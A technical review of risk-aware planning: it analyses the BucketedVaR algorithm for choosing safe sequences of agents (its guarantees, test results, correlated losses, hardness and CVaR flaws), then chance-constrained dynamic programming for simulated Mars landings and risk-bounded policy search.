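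For α = 0.10, the user wants the 90th percentile of the path's loss. The theorem guarantees only that the estimate is at least the 51st percentile (1 − 0.10 − 0.39 = 0.51), which is close to the median. With the same settings, it guarantees nothing for graphs with 29 or more nodes.

Reducing γ to 0.01 takes about 15 million runs per batch, since n must be 13² × 18.05 / (2 × 0.01²). The required number of runs grows slightly faster than the square of the number of nodes, because of the logarithm. The number of portions has much less effect. Using 1,000 instead of 100 would raise γ only from 0.39 to 0.44.

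Some of this comes from rounding up in the proof. Each path in the 16-room graph has eight steps, and the graph's 16 edges need 82,416 batches, although the theorem allows for 1.7 million. Using the actual numbers reduces γ to about 0.22, which would guarantee the 68th percentile, still well short of the 90th. The remaining gap is large because the proof allows for the biggest plausible error at every step and adds up all the errors.

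In practice, estimates can be much better than the theorem guarantees, and users can check them with less computation. After the algorithm returns a path and a value q, the user can run the whole path 10,000 more times and count how often every agent stays within q. Because q was fixed before these runs, a standard bound for proportions (Hoeffding's inequality) applies. With 95% confidence, the true chance of staying within q is at least the observed share minus 0.012. On an eight-step path, this takes 80,000 agent runs and avoids adding up errors across steps. Shabadi and Alur also use fresh runs to assess their estimates. This check shows whether the returned path is as safe as estimated, but not whether another path is safer.

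### Distance from the best path

By Theorem 2, if the losses along every path are independent, the estimate q is at most the (1 − α + α²/2)-quantile of the loss of the best path in the graph as the numbers of runs and portions grow. For α = 0.10, this bound is the 90.5th percentile, while the best possible answer is the 90th.

The proof starts by splitting α along the best path so that every step has the same VaR, q*. Step i then exceeds q* with probability α_i, and these probabilities add up to α. For independent losses, the chance that every step stays within q* is

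∏(1 − α_i) ≤ ∏ e^(−α_i) = e^(−α) < 1 − α + α²/2.

The first inequality holds because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x). The last follows from the series e^(−α) = 1 − α + α²/2 − α³/6 + …. To confirm it, Shabadi and Alur take the difference 1 − α + α²/2 − e^(−α). Both the difference and its slope are zero at α = 0, and its second derivative, 1 − e^(−α), is positive for α > 0, so the difference is positive there too.

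The best path therefore stays within q* with probability below 1 − α + α²/2, so q* is no higher than the quantile at that level. With enough portions, BucketedVaR considers this path and a split arbitrarily close to this one. It returns the lowest value it finds, so its estimate ends up no higher than q*.

| α | Percentile requested | Highest percentile under Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 95.125 |
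| 0.10 | 90 | 90.5 |
| 0.20 | 80 | 82 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 62.5 |

The union bound overcounts by at most α²/2. For independent steps i and j, the chance that both exceed the limit is α_i α_j. The sum over all pairs is (α² − ∑α_i²)/2, which is less than α²/2. The union bound overcounts by no more than this sum, so the true outage probability is greater than α − α²/2.

This second argument only requires every pair of steps to be independent, which is weaker than full independence. *Decoupling Maximal Inequalities* (2023) similarly shows that, for non-negative random quantities in general, pairwise independence is enough to bound their maximum about as well as full independence does.

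Theorem 2 limits the error in the percentile, but the error in the loss itself can still be large. Suppose one path has two independent steps, each with a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.0513 and otherwise 1. Both losses are 1 with probability 0.9487² ≈ 0.90003, so the VaR at level 0.10 is 1. However, the steps require shares of 0.0513 each, and their total of 0.1026 exceeds the budget of 0.10. BucketedVaR therefore gives this path a value of 1,000, however many runs and portions it uses. If the only other path always has a loss of 900, the algorithm chooses that path. This happens only when a path's chance of success is between 90% and 90.5%, but it can matter when losses take a few widely spaced values.

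### The number of agent runs

Shabadi and Alur give a running time of O(n(d + 1)²|V|²). The graph has |V|(d + 1) labels, each label may have to be compared with up to that many labels at earlier nodes, and each comparison uses n runs. The running time therefore grows polynomially, even when the number of paths grows exponentially.

The formula assumes that each agent run takes a fixed, modest amount of computation, but there are many runs. For the 16-room graph, following the algorithm's steps literally takes 82,416 batches of 10,000 runs, or about 824 million agent runs. Running each of the 16 paths 10,000 times takes only 1.28 million agent runs, since each path has eight agents.

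Reusing runs across different values of k, the total number of portions, would eliminate most of them. The runs that start from the inputs stored with a label at node u do not depend on k, so one batch could be used for every k. That leaves 1,616 batches, or about 16 million runs. If the two-way choices continued in the same pattern, then from eight choices onwards this version would need fewer runs than trying every path. With 30 choices, it would need about 121 million runs, compared with more than 600 trillion for trying every path.

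Sixteen million runs may be acceptable for simulated robots, but probably not for language-model agents. At a hypothetical price of one cent per run, the agent runs would cost about $160,000.

### Threshold search without portions

If each agent's loss distribution does not depend on the route taken to reach that agent, threshold search can solve the problem that BucketedVaR approximates, without dividing the budget into portions. The argument for this is derived here, not taken from Shabadi and Alur's paper.

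Let p_e(ℓ) be the chance that agent e's loss exceeds ℓ. The planner can split α among the agents on a path so that every agent's VaR is at most ℓ exactly when the sum of p_e(ℓ) along the path is at most α. If the sum is at most α, the planner can give each agent a share equal to p_e(ℓ) and add anything left over to any one of them, which keeps every agent's VaR at or below ℓ. Conversely, if every agent's VaR is at most ℓ under some split, then each agent's share α_e is at least p_e(ℓ). The shares add up to α, so the sum of p_e(ℓ) is at most α.

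The lowest ceiling the union bound can give is therefore the smallest ℓ at which the exceedance chances along some path sum to at most α. The binary search for independent steps also finds this ℓ if we replace the weights −ln F_e(ℓ) with p_e(ℓ) and the bound −ln(1 − α) with α.

In the example with A, B and C, the sum at ℓ = 2 is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 through A and more than 1 through B, so neither path passes. At ℓ = 3, the sum through B falls to 0 + 0.05 = 0.05, so the search returns B followed by C, with a value of 3, the same result as BucketedVaR.

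This version needs one batch of runs per agent, so the 16-room graph needs 16 batches, or 160,000 runs. The search chooses a limit from at most 160,000 sampled losses, which takes about 18 shortest-path calculations on a very small graph. The error is smaller because the guarantee only has to cover 16 batches and the eight steps of each path. By the argument for Theorem 1, the equivalent of γ is about 0.14 at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2 million runs per agent.

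The equivalence also extends Theorem 2 to losses that take only a few values. The original proof assumes that some split gives every step the same VaR and uses exactly α, but such a split may not exist for these losses. For any limit below the smallest ℓ that passes, the steps' chances of exceeding the limit add up to more than α on every path. If the losses are independent, even the best path then stays within that limit with a probability below e^(−α), which leads to the same quantile as before.

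The closest published method, by Punnen and Zhang, solves a different problem. It finds a flow that carries a required amount through a network while minimizing the largest weight of any link used. Their approximate version of threshold search runs an incomplete flow calculation at each limit. If the flow falls far enough short of the requirement, the limit is certainly too low. If the shortfall is smaller, the limit may or may not be too low, and the algorithm provisionally accepts it. Sampling creates a similar range of uncertainty for agents. If a path's estimated chances add up to nearly α, the true sum may be slightly above or below α, and a cautious planner would reject the limit.

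If the losses are known to be independent, the logarithmic weights are better because they give the exact VaR. In the example with losses of 1 and 1,000, they would find the path with a VaR of 1. The summed chances still give an upper bound when losses are dependent, but only if each agent's loss distribution is the same on every route, because the planner uses one weight for an agent wherever it appears. BucketedVaR avoids this requirement in its estimates by running each agent on the outputs of a particular route. But it keeps only one route per label, so it can drop a partial route with a slightly higher loss that would have given the next agent much better inputs.

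## The agent-sequence algorithm in tests, and where its guarantee stops

Shabadi and Alur tested BucketedVaR on four simulated control tasks. The agents are controllers that they trained with reinforcement learning.

- In 16-Rooms, a point has to cross a four-by-four grid of rooms, with two possible routes at each of four stages. This gives 16 paths of eight agents.
- In Fetch, a robotic arm moves to an object, grips it, lifts it and carries it along one of two trajectories. Both paths have five agents.
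- DroneNav is the two-route drone example.
- BoxRelay is the task with the battery-powered player. The player can exchange the first box for either of two others, and one of these offers two exits, so there are three routes. The starting positions are random, and the controllers see only camera images.

The baseline ran every path 10,000 times and picked the one with the lowest estimated VaR. BucketedVaR also used 10,000 runs for each estimate. Shabadi and Alur then ran the best path another 10,000 times and counted how often its loss stayed within the estimate, with a target of 90% at α = 0.10.

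| Task | BucketedVaR estimate | Baseline estimate | Fresh runs within the BucketedVaR estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-Rooms | −0.0135 | −0.0135 | 91.24% |
| Fetch | 0.3483 | 0.3393 | 90.92% |
| DroneNav | −0.330 | −0.330 | 89.77% |
| BoxRelay | 176 | 175 | 90.90% |

BucketedVaR chose the baseline's path on every task. The largest coverage error at any level was in 16-Rooms at α = 0.20, where the estimate covered 82.74% of fresh runs instead of 80%. These results are far better than Theorem 1's guarantee, which for 16-Rooms is only about the median with these settings.

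The union bound does not explain the extra 1.24 points in 16-Rooms at α = 0.10, because the baseline doesn't use the bound and has the same coverage. Sampling noise could be the cause, but the excess is about three times the typical size of that noise.

In 16-Rooms, the algorithm split the budget unevenly, giving the eight agents 16, 0, 10, 23, 19, 11, 7 and 14 of the 100 portions. The second agent needed none because its loss never exceeded the estimate in 10,000 runs. An even split would have given it an eighth of the budget.

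The tests provide less evidence about choosing paths in large graphs, because all four graphs were small enough to enumerate every path, and two of them offered only two paths. The results tables give values only for the best path, so they don't show how close the alternatives were. Shabadi and Alur did not test any language-model agents, although one of their two opening examples is about such agents.

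The path with the lowest risk can still be a poor one. In Fetch, the baseline's VaR was positive even at α = 0.20, and a positive loss means some agent failed its subtask. The arm therefore failed in at least about a fifth of runs, even on the better of its two paths.

### Longer paths and correlated losses

To test longer sequences, Shabadi and Alur repeated the best 16-Rooms path up to five times, giving up to 40 agents. They drew separate trajectories for each repetition, so the repetitions were independent by construction. The estimates stayed close to the target. In their slides, they claim that the method scales efficiently to big graphs, but this test graph had only one path, so it tested the estimate of a long path's risk but not the choice between paths.

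Another test replaced the agents with artificial losses. The loss of step i was

L_i = ρC + √(1 − ρ²) X_i,

where C is the same for every step and X_i is different for each. C and all the X_i are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Shabadi and Alur found that the estimates remained reasonable up to ρ = 0.5.

The correlation between two losses is ρ², although ρ is called the correlation level. The losses share only the term ρC, so their covariance is ρ², and each has variance 1. The reported tolerance therefore extends to a correlation of 0.25.

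The error can be calculated for eight steps and α = 0.10. Every step has the same distribution, so the best split is even and gives each step 0.0125. The ceiling is then 2.24, and a single loss stays within it 98.75% of the time.

| ρ | Correlation between losses | Chance that the whole path stays within 2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 91.5% |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 93.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 98.75% |

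With full correlation, the eight losses are the same number, so the path stays within the ceiling whenever one step does. The true VaR is 1.28. The estimate overstates the risk, so the error is on the cautious side.

A cautious estimate can still lead to the wrong choice, as in the earlier example of two steps that fail in the same strong wind. A test with a single path cannot reveal this kind of mistake.

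### What one agent leaves to the next

The artificial losses also leave out a more serious kind of dependence, in which an agent's loss depends on the state the previous agent leaves behind.

Suppose two routes lead to a junction, and the same agent continues from there to the goal. All the losses are certain.

| Route to the junction | Loss so far | Next agent's loss | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
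| First | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first route leaves the next agent badly placed, perhaps moving fast toward a wall. BucketedVaR compares the routes at the junction, keeps the first because its loss is only 1, and returns a plan whose worst step has a loss of 9. More runs and more portions don't help, because every label at the junction holds the first route. Theorem 1 still holds, because the returned value is a correct upper bound for the returned path.

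Theorem 2 does not apply here because it assumes that each agent has the same loss distribution whatever route precedes it. It also assumes that losses are independent between agents, which is trivially true here because the losses are certain.

Shabadi and Alur defend independence by arguing that their losses measure an agent's behaviour rather than its performance on the task, and that safety, fairness and privacy are often separate from success. This can be true if the designer defines the loss carefully. In their literacy example, invented information means data that comes from neither the sources nor the model's context. If the first agent invents a figure, the second can plot it without adding to its own loss, because the figure is already in its context. But if the first agent returns a table with a decade missing, the second may be more likely to make numbers up.

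The defence fits the paper's own tests less well. In 16-Rooms and Fetch, the loss depends on task performance because it measures both whether the agent avoided danger and whether it reached its target. For example, an arm that fails to grip the object cannot lift it. The Fetch estimates were still close to the baseline's, but that doesn't show that the losses are independent. If one agent causes nearly all the high losses, giving it nearly the whole budget is accurate even if the losses are dependent.

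In BoxRelay, an agent's loss includes the time the previous agent spent carrying the same box. The previous agent's own loss is minus infinity, so no loss includes that time until the carry ends. If two routes merged halfway through a carry, their labels would not show which one had used more battery.

Shabadi and Alur also trained each controller on the end states that the previous controller produced. This prepares an agent for the states it will receive, and so reduces the problem at the junction. Ready-made agents lack this preparation. The training may also have made agreement with the baseline more likely, if later controllers were trained mainly on states from the routes that BucketedVaR kept.

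For language-model agents, the evidence on dependence between step errors is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks got longer, and inferred that step errors are positively correlated. But if each step's failure rate is fixed, positive correlation usually raises the chance that all the steps succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the effect of correlation with a coin toss that decides two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If both succeed on heads, the chance that both succeed is 1/2. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is 0. Multiplying the two success rates gives 1/4 in both cases. Higher failure rates in later steps more easily explain a faster-than-linear decline.

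*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) divided the work of multi-agent systems into four stages and found that 67% of failed runs had problems in at least two. Independent failures could produce a similar figure. If each stage failed half the time, 73% of the runs with any failure would have two or more. The integration stage never failed alone, which is a stronger sign of dependence. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) found no joint failures between two models that voted on the same questions, though about three would be expected if their failures were independent. However, each model's failures were concentrated on a few of the seven substances tested, and the two sets of substances had a 4/7 chance of not overlapping.

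A planner could keep several routes in each label, sorted by the kind of state they leave behind. It could also count the loss from a bad hand-off against the agent that caused it. In the example above, this would raise the first route's loss at the junction from 1 to 9, so the planner would keep the second route. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a similar convention for success and failure, in which a step counts as failed if it makes a later failure inevitable. It is difficult to know in advance what the next agent will find hard, especially if several different agents could come next.

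*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) sets a condition on the hand-off. If the hand-off meets an agreed requirement, the second agent's chance of fulfilling its contract must not depend on whether the first agent fulfilled its own. For a drone, the requirement might be to arrive at least a metre from any wall. That requirement would not be enough if the drone could still arrive too fast for the next controller to turn it.

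### Why a fixed plan is harder to find than a policy

No algorithm can solve the junction problem both quickly and correctly on every agent graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty comes from fixing the plan in advance. Suppose the first agent leaves a robot on the left or the right of a room with equal probability. Two agents are available for the next step, one that works only from the left and one that works only from the right. A policy that checks the robot's position before choosing the second agent always succeeds, while either fixed plan fails half the time.

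The policy is also easier to compute, because dynamic programming can solve for its choice on the left and its choice on the right separately. A fixed plan needs one choice that works for both sides, and after many steps, each choice has to suit every state the robot might be in.

A fixed plan corresponds to a Markov decision process in which the planner never observes the state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that planning in this case is NP-complete. With full observation and a fixed number of steps, dynamic programming solves the problem in polynomial time. With partial observation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder than NP-complete. Letting a policy react to observations therefore makes planning easier only if it observes the full state.

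Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that even finding a plan close to the best is hard without observations. Their proof uses 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A clause holds if at least one of its three given settings is met. The construction, adapted here to an agent graph, works as follows.

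1. The first agent draws one of the formula's m clauses at random and passes it on.
2. For each variable in turn, the path goes through one of two agents. One sets the variable to true and the other sets it to false. Each agent passes on the clause and a note of whether any setting so far satisfies it.
3. The last agent has a loss of 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it doesn't. All other losses are 0.

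If some list of settings satisfies every clause, the matching path always has a loss of 0. If no list does, every path violates at least one clause and has a loss of 1 with probability at least 1/m. For any α below 1/m, the lowest VaR is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An algorithm that found the best path would therefore also solve 3SAT.

Lusena and colleagues widen the gap by putting m² copies of the construction in a row. If no list of settings works, the chance of getting through all the copies is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is no more than e^(−m). With three clauses, this bound is already below 5%, so the problem stays hard at α = 0.10 or any other fixed level. A policy that could see the drawn clause would never fail, because it could always choose a setting that satisfies that clause.

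The losses along each path are independent in this construction, because only the last agent in each copy has a random loss and each copy draws its own clause. The problem is hard because the last agent's loss distribution changes with the route. Independence along each path is therefore not enough for an efficient algorithm to find the best path.

These results concern the worst case. Lusena and colleagues note that existing algorithms are fast and accurate on many problems, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) mentions special cases of the unobserved problem that have polynomial-time solutions. The advantage of policies is also limited in practice, because "polynomial time" means polynomial in the number of states, and when one language model passes a page of text to another, there are far too many possible pages to list.

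### The CVaR estimate

Shabadi and Alur estimate CVaR by averaging the values in the goal's labels for 1 to d portions. However, each label holds the lowest VaR of any path at that label's level, and the path with the lowest VaR can differ between levels.

Suppose there are two one-step paths. Path P has a loss of 0 with probability 0.92 and 10 otherwise, while path Q always has a loss of 4. Q has the lower VaR (4) at levels below 0.08, and P has the lower VaR (0) from 0.08 upwards. For α = 0.10, the estimated CVaR approaches 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 as the number of portions grows.

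Neither path has a CVaR of 3.2. The worst 10% of outcomes average 8 for P and 4 for Q. The goal's last label gives P as the path, so a user who followed it and relied on the estimate would expect an average tail loss of 3.2 when the actual average is 8.

The averaging formula also tends to underestimate CVaR for a single path. VaR falls as the level rises, and the formula uses the value at the upper end of each interval of levels, where VaR is lowest. The union bound raises the estimate, so the net error can be in either direction. The CVaR estimate is therefore not necessarily an upper bound, even when the VaR estimates used to compute it are. In 16-Rooms at α = 0.05, the estimate was −0.0051 and covered 96.55% of fresh runs, while the baseline's was −0.0045 and covered 98.70%.

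Separately, the published DroneNav VaRs and CVaRs are inconsistent. The VaR stays between −0.339 and −0.328 from level 0.05 to level 0.20, and the CVaR at level 0.05 is 17.654. Together, these figures imply a CVaR of about 4.2 at level 0.20, but the published value is 17.648. The VaRs and CVaRs must come from different losses or different scales. The baseline has nearly the same CVaRs, so BucketedVaR is not the cause.

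A safer procedure is to collect the paths stored in the goal's labels, run each one many times and compare their CVaRs. This would find Q in the example. It can still miss the best path, because a path may have the lowest average across levels without being the best at any of them. A third path, with a loss of 4.5 with probability 0.08 and 1 otherwise, has a CVaR of 3.8. That is lower than Q's, but Q is better than this path at every level below 0.08, and P is better at every level above.

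### Noisy judges and bandit methods

A simulator can measure the distance to a wall exactly, but nobody has an equally exact measure of how much a language model invented. Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that the loss may then have to come from another language model or from human annotators, and that their scores can be expensive and noisy.

Noise in the judge's scores matters more for the worst step than for an average, because a single false alarm can decide the score of the whole path. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a severe violation in 2% of harmless steps, independently. On an eight-step path, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14.9%, so the VaR at level 0.10 would be severe even if no agent did anything wrong. On a two-step path the chance is only 4%, so the planner would favor shorter paths even when longer ones were just as safe. Missed violations make a dangerous path look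 safe. More runs don't correct either error, since they only give a more precise estimate of the judge's scores. Checking a sample of the scores by hand would at least show how often the judge is wrong.

The number of runs is the other practical obstacle. If the user wants only the best path and not an estimate of its risk, Shabadi and Alur suggest a multi-armed bandit method. It uses the losses observed on each path to choose which to try next, so it runs clearly bad paths only a few times. Shabadi and Alur cite existing work on risk-aware bandits but have not developed a version for agent graphs.

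The savings would depend on how different the paths are. Telling a 10% outage probability from a 12% one takes roughly 4,000 runs of each path at the usual statistical standards, and a bandit method would still need most of those runs if the two best paths had those probabilities. The method could share observations between all the paths that use the same agent, but this again assumes the agent behaves the same way on every route. Treating each path as a separate option avoids the assumption but makes the number of options exponential. If the method learns during real use, its early trials of bad paths cause real losses, so an operator would want to run those trials in simulation first.

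## Landing a spacecraft within a total failure budget

Mission operators often don't need the safest possible policy. Before NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers landed, operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by checking that the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Among policies that meet such a threshold, the planner can choose on other grounds, such as how far the rover will have to drive. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) presents an algorithm for this choice and tests it on simulated landings. A lander has to make its own decisions on the way down because a signal can take longer to travel between Mars and Earth (14 minutes when the Curiosity rover landed in 2012) than the landing itself takes (7 minutes for Curiosity).

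### One limit for the whole mission

The aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy

Pr(the state is safe at every step) ≥ 1 − Δ.

This requirement is a *joint chance constraint*. The total failure budget, Δ, limits the outage probability of the whole mission. Limiting each step separately is much weaker, because a 1% limit at each of 50 independent steps would allow the mission to fail 39.5% of the time.

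Ordinary dynamic programming assigns each step a cost that depends only on the current state and action. Mission failure can't be expressed this way, because a violation at step 7 turns a success into a failure only if there was no violation at steps 1 to 6. Expected cost and the chance of success can each be computed recursively, but a planner that weighs one against the other also has to track whether the mission has already failed, because after a failure only the cost matters.

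The failure penalty discussed earlier doesn't enforce the budget either. An arbitrary penalty puts no explicit limit on the probability of failure, according to Ono and Kuwata's summary in NASA Tech Briefs (2013). The planner can check how safe the policy is only after solving the problem.

### Searching for the right penalty

The method of Ono and colleagues also uses a penalty, but it searches for the value that meets the budget. First, it replaces the joint failure probability with its union bound, the sum of the steps' separate chances of being unsafe. This equals the expected number of unsafe steps, which is an ordinary sum of step costs. The planner requires this summed risk to be at most Δ and gives each unsafe step a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the recursion is

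J_k(x) = min over actions u of { g_k(x, u) + λ·I_k(x) + E[J_{k+1}(next state)] },

where g_k is the cost of the step and I_k(x) is 1 if state x is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The search for λ works as follows.

1. Solve the recursion with λ = 0. If the cheapest policy is already within the budget, return it.
2. Find the lowest summed risk that any policy can achieve. If it exceeds Δ, report that the problem has no solution.
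3. Otherwise, start with an interval of multipliers whose lower end gives too much risk and whose upper end gives an acceptable amount.
4. Pick a λ inside the interval, solve the recursion, and compute the summed risk of the resulting policy with a second backward pass.
5. If the risk is too high, make λ the new lower end. Otherwise, make it the new upper end.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the remaining error is below a chosen tolerance, and return the policy for the upper end.

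The search works because raising λ never raises the summed risk of the best policy. It typically takes 10 to 30 rounds, regardless of the number of states. Step 2 can give a false alarm, since a policy may be within the budget even when its summed risk exceeds it.

### A two-step descent

Suppose a lander has two stages, with a careful and a quick option at each. In the first stage, the careful option uses 12 kg of fuel and never fails, while the quick one uses 2 kg and fails with probability 2%. In the second, the careful option uses 8 kg and never fails, while the quick one uses 5 kg and fails with probability 1%. Failures are independent, and for simplicity each option uses the same amount of fuel whether or not it fails.

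| First stage | Second stage | Fuel | Summed risk | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 20 kg | 0% | 0% |
| careful | quick | 17 kg | 1% | 1% |
| quick | careful | 10 kg | 2% | 2% |
| quick | quick | 7 kg | 3% | 2.98% |

For a given λ, the second stage is quick when 5 + 0.01λ is less than 8, which means λ is below 300. The first stage is quick when 2 + 0.02λ is less than 12, which means λ is below 500.

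Suppose the budget is 2%. At λ = 200 both stages are quick, and their risks sum to 3%, which exceeds the budget. At λ = 400 only the first stage is quick, which gives a risk of 2% and uses 10 kg. This is the best policy within the budget.

With a budget of 1%, the best policy is careful in the first stage and quick in the second, and uses 17 kg. No multiplier λ selects this policy, because the second stage is quick only if λ is at most 300 and the first is careful only if λ is at least 500. The search converges to 500, where the risk jumps from 2% to 0%, and returns the policy that is careful in both stages and uses 20 kg.

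Choosing randomly between two policies closes this gap. If a coin toss before launch decides between careful–careful and quick–careful, the failure probability averages 1% and fuel use averages 15 kg, less fuel than any single policy within the budget uses. Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, proved that with one constraint, a random choice between two policies is enough to reach the lowest average cost. They also proved that the saving over the best single policy, here 2 kg, equals the *duality gap*, the difference between the best single policy's cost and the highest lower bound that any multiplier gives.

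The benefit of randomising varies a lot from problem to problem. It improved the objective on 37 of 200 maps with random obstacles and made no difference on the rest. In another test, with a 2% budget, it cut the expected path length from 130.8 to 104.2 by having the robot take a shorter, riskier path 83% of the time. The earlier objection to such mixtures applies here, because whenever the robot takes that path, it has a 2.28% chance of hitting an obstacle, which is over the budget.

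### Guarantees on risk and cost

Any policy the algorithm returns has a true failure probability within the budget, because the summed risk is at most Δ and the true probability can't exceed the summed risk. This depends on the model being right, including the assumed distribution of steering errors.

The algorithm also gives a limit on how much the returned policy could be improved. Let C be its expected cost and r its summed risk. It has the lowest possible value of cost plus λ times summed risk, so any other policy with cost C′ and summed risk r′ satisfies

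C′ + λr′ ≥ C + λr.

If the other policy is within the budget, r′ is at most Δ, so C − C′ ≤ λ(Δ − r). In the lander example with a 1% budget, this limit is 500 × 0.01 = 5 kg, and the actual excess was 3 kg. Ono and colleagues derive a second limit from the lower end of the interval and use whichever is smaller.

The comparison covers only policies whose summed risk is within Δ. With a budget of 2.99%, the policy that is quick twice is acceptable because it fails 2.98% of the time, but the method excludes it because its summed risk is 3%. The method would instead return the 10 kg policy, with an error limit of λ × 0.0099, or about 2.97 kg near λ = 300. The excluded policy uses 7 kg, so the actual difference of 3 kg is only just over the limit. When the union bound is looser, the loss from excluding a policy can far exceed the reported limit.

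### Simulated landings on Mars

The landing simulation has three stages, each of which moves the predicted landing point and then adds a random error.

| Stage | Largest correction | Error (three standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering during entry | 3,000 m | 500 m |
| Powered descent | 20 m | 10 m |
| Hazard avoidance | 6 m | 2 m |

The map covers a 2 km square of East Margaritifer, a site on Mars. At a resolution of one metre, it has four million possible positions at each stage. Images from the HiRISE camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter show where slopes and rocks make landing unsafe. The researchers placed nine science targets on the map, and the planner tries to minimise the length of the shortest drive from the landing point that visits a required number of them.

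| Failure budget | Multiplier found | Failure probability | Expected drive | Most it could be improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 m | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 m | 0.016% | 645.49 m | 0.67 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 m | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 0.005 m |

The driving distance in the middle row comes from the 2016 paper. The 2014 paper gives 644.82 m, which is lower by exactly the 0.67 m error limit, so that figure is probably the lower bound on the cost rather than the policy's own cost.

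The right penalty would be hard to guess, because raising it by about 10%, from 725 to 801, makes failure about 60 times less likely. The lander aims near target D with a 1% budget and near target E with the two smaller budgets. Target E requires a longer drive but has fewer obstacles around it. The switch happens at a multiplier of about 800, where the failure probability drops from 0.574% to 0.016%. No multiplier gives a failure probability between these two, so with a budget of 0.1% the returned policy uses only about a sixth of the budget.

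Ono and colleagues say that part of the budget goes unused because no other policy within it has a lower cost. The method can't establish this, for the same reason that it missed the 17 kg policy in the two-step example. Aiming slightly closer to the science targets near E might well shorten the drive and still meet the budget. But this would save at most 0.67 m, so the gap hardly matters here.

Their random mixture achieves that saving by choosing the policy near E with probability 84.9% and the riskier one with probability 15.1%. They suggest thinking of 1,000 landers, of which 999 must succeed, with 849 going to one site and 151 to the riskier one. The expected number of failures is then one, and about 86% of that risk falls on the 151. Each lander sent to the riskier site has a chance of failure nearly six times the budget.

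Accepting more risk may shorten the drive by less than the table suggests. In the 2014 paper's map of final-stage costs, all unsafe ground has a value equal to the multiplier, which implies that a crash counts as zero metres of driving. If so, dividing each expected drive by the probability of success gives an average for successful landings of 644.2 m with a 1% budget and 645.6 m with either smaller budget. Most of the 7.7 m apparently saved by accepting a 1% risk would then come from counting crashed rovers as driving zero metres. With a multiplier below about 640 m, hitting a rock would even score better than landing safely. Counting only successful missions, as Roche and colleagues do, avoids this distortion.

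Over 40 runs with random science targets, the algorithm took an average of 188 seconds and 16 rounds on a desktop computer. A spacecraft wouldn't have to repeat this work during the descent, because it could carry the finished policy as a table. To check the error limit, Ono and colleagues ran the algorithm on 100 simplified problems with only the entry stage, for which they could try all four million aiming points. The policy was exactly optimal in 24 of them, and the error was within the limit in all 100.

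### Policy search with a risk threshold

*RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016), from MIT and the Australian National University, describes a planner for agents that can't observe the full state and have to act on noisy sensor readings. The planner builds a tree of possible actions and observations and looks for the best deterministic policy whose *execution risk*, the chance of violating a safety requirement at any time from now on, stays below a threshold.

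The planner discards a branch as soon as an optimistic estimate of its risk exceeds what the budget allows. Suppose the total budget is 1%, the agent reaches a branch with probability 0.5, and the other branches will use at least 0.2 percentage points of the budget. This branch can then have a risk of at most (1% − 0.2%)/0.5 = 1.6%. If its optimistic estimate is 2%, the planner can discard it without exploring it further. This is safe only if the estimate never exceeds the true risk. Engineers Ireland gives the example of a drive that would take too long even in a straight line at the top permitted speed, so there is no need to examine the actual roads.

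The search can find policies that cannot be found with any multiplier, such as the 17 kg policy for the lander. It also produces contingency plans with different thresholds for different failures. For example, operators of an underwater robot might accept a 90% chance of collecting every sensor reading but require a 99.9% chance of avoiding a high-speed collision with a rock face.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With partial observation, the planner has to distinguish between histories. Alyassi and Khonji (2023) explain in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* that the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the mission. Good estimates let the planner discard most of the search tree, but they are hard to design for an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, the search may have to go through every policy, according to *Vulcan*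 (2018), which proposes a sampling-based alternative.

Stopping the search early is also risky. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which the simplest estimate assigns zero risk to a branch the planner hasn't explored. A plan that leads into this branch can then appear to meet the threshold when it doesn't. The multiplier method is safer to stop early, because once it has found one acceptable multiplier, it always has a policy within the budget.

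Sources disagree about whether the search always finds the best policy. Its developers describe the policies as optimal, but *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) states that they are not always optimal and that the planner gives no limit on the error. That paper describes a planner that picks the best permitted action at each level. Such a rule can use the budget where it gains less. Suppose an observation leads to either of two situations with equal probability, and in each a shortcut has a 2% risk of failure, so a total budget of 1% is enough for one shortcut. If the first shortcut saves 3 minutes and the second saves 10, a planner that settles the first situation before considering the second would use the budget on the smaller saving.

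If the agent can observe the full state, the planner can merge histories that lead to the same state at the same time. Alyassi and Khonji do this with an integer programme whose size grows only polynomially with the length of the mission. Solving it can still take exponential time, because finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. The lander example shows a likely reason. With many stages, deciding where to be quick is a version of the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit). The multiplier method is fast because it doesn't solve that problem exactly, which can leave a gap.

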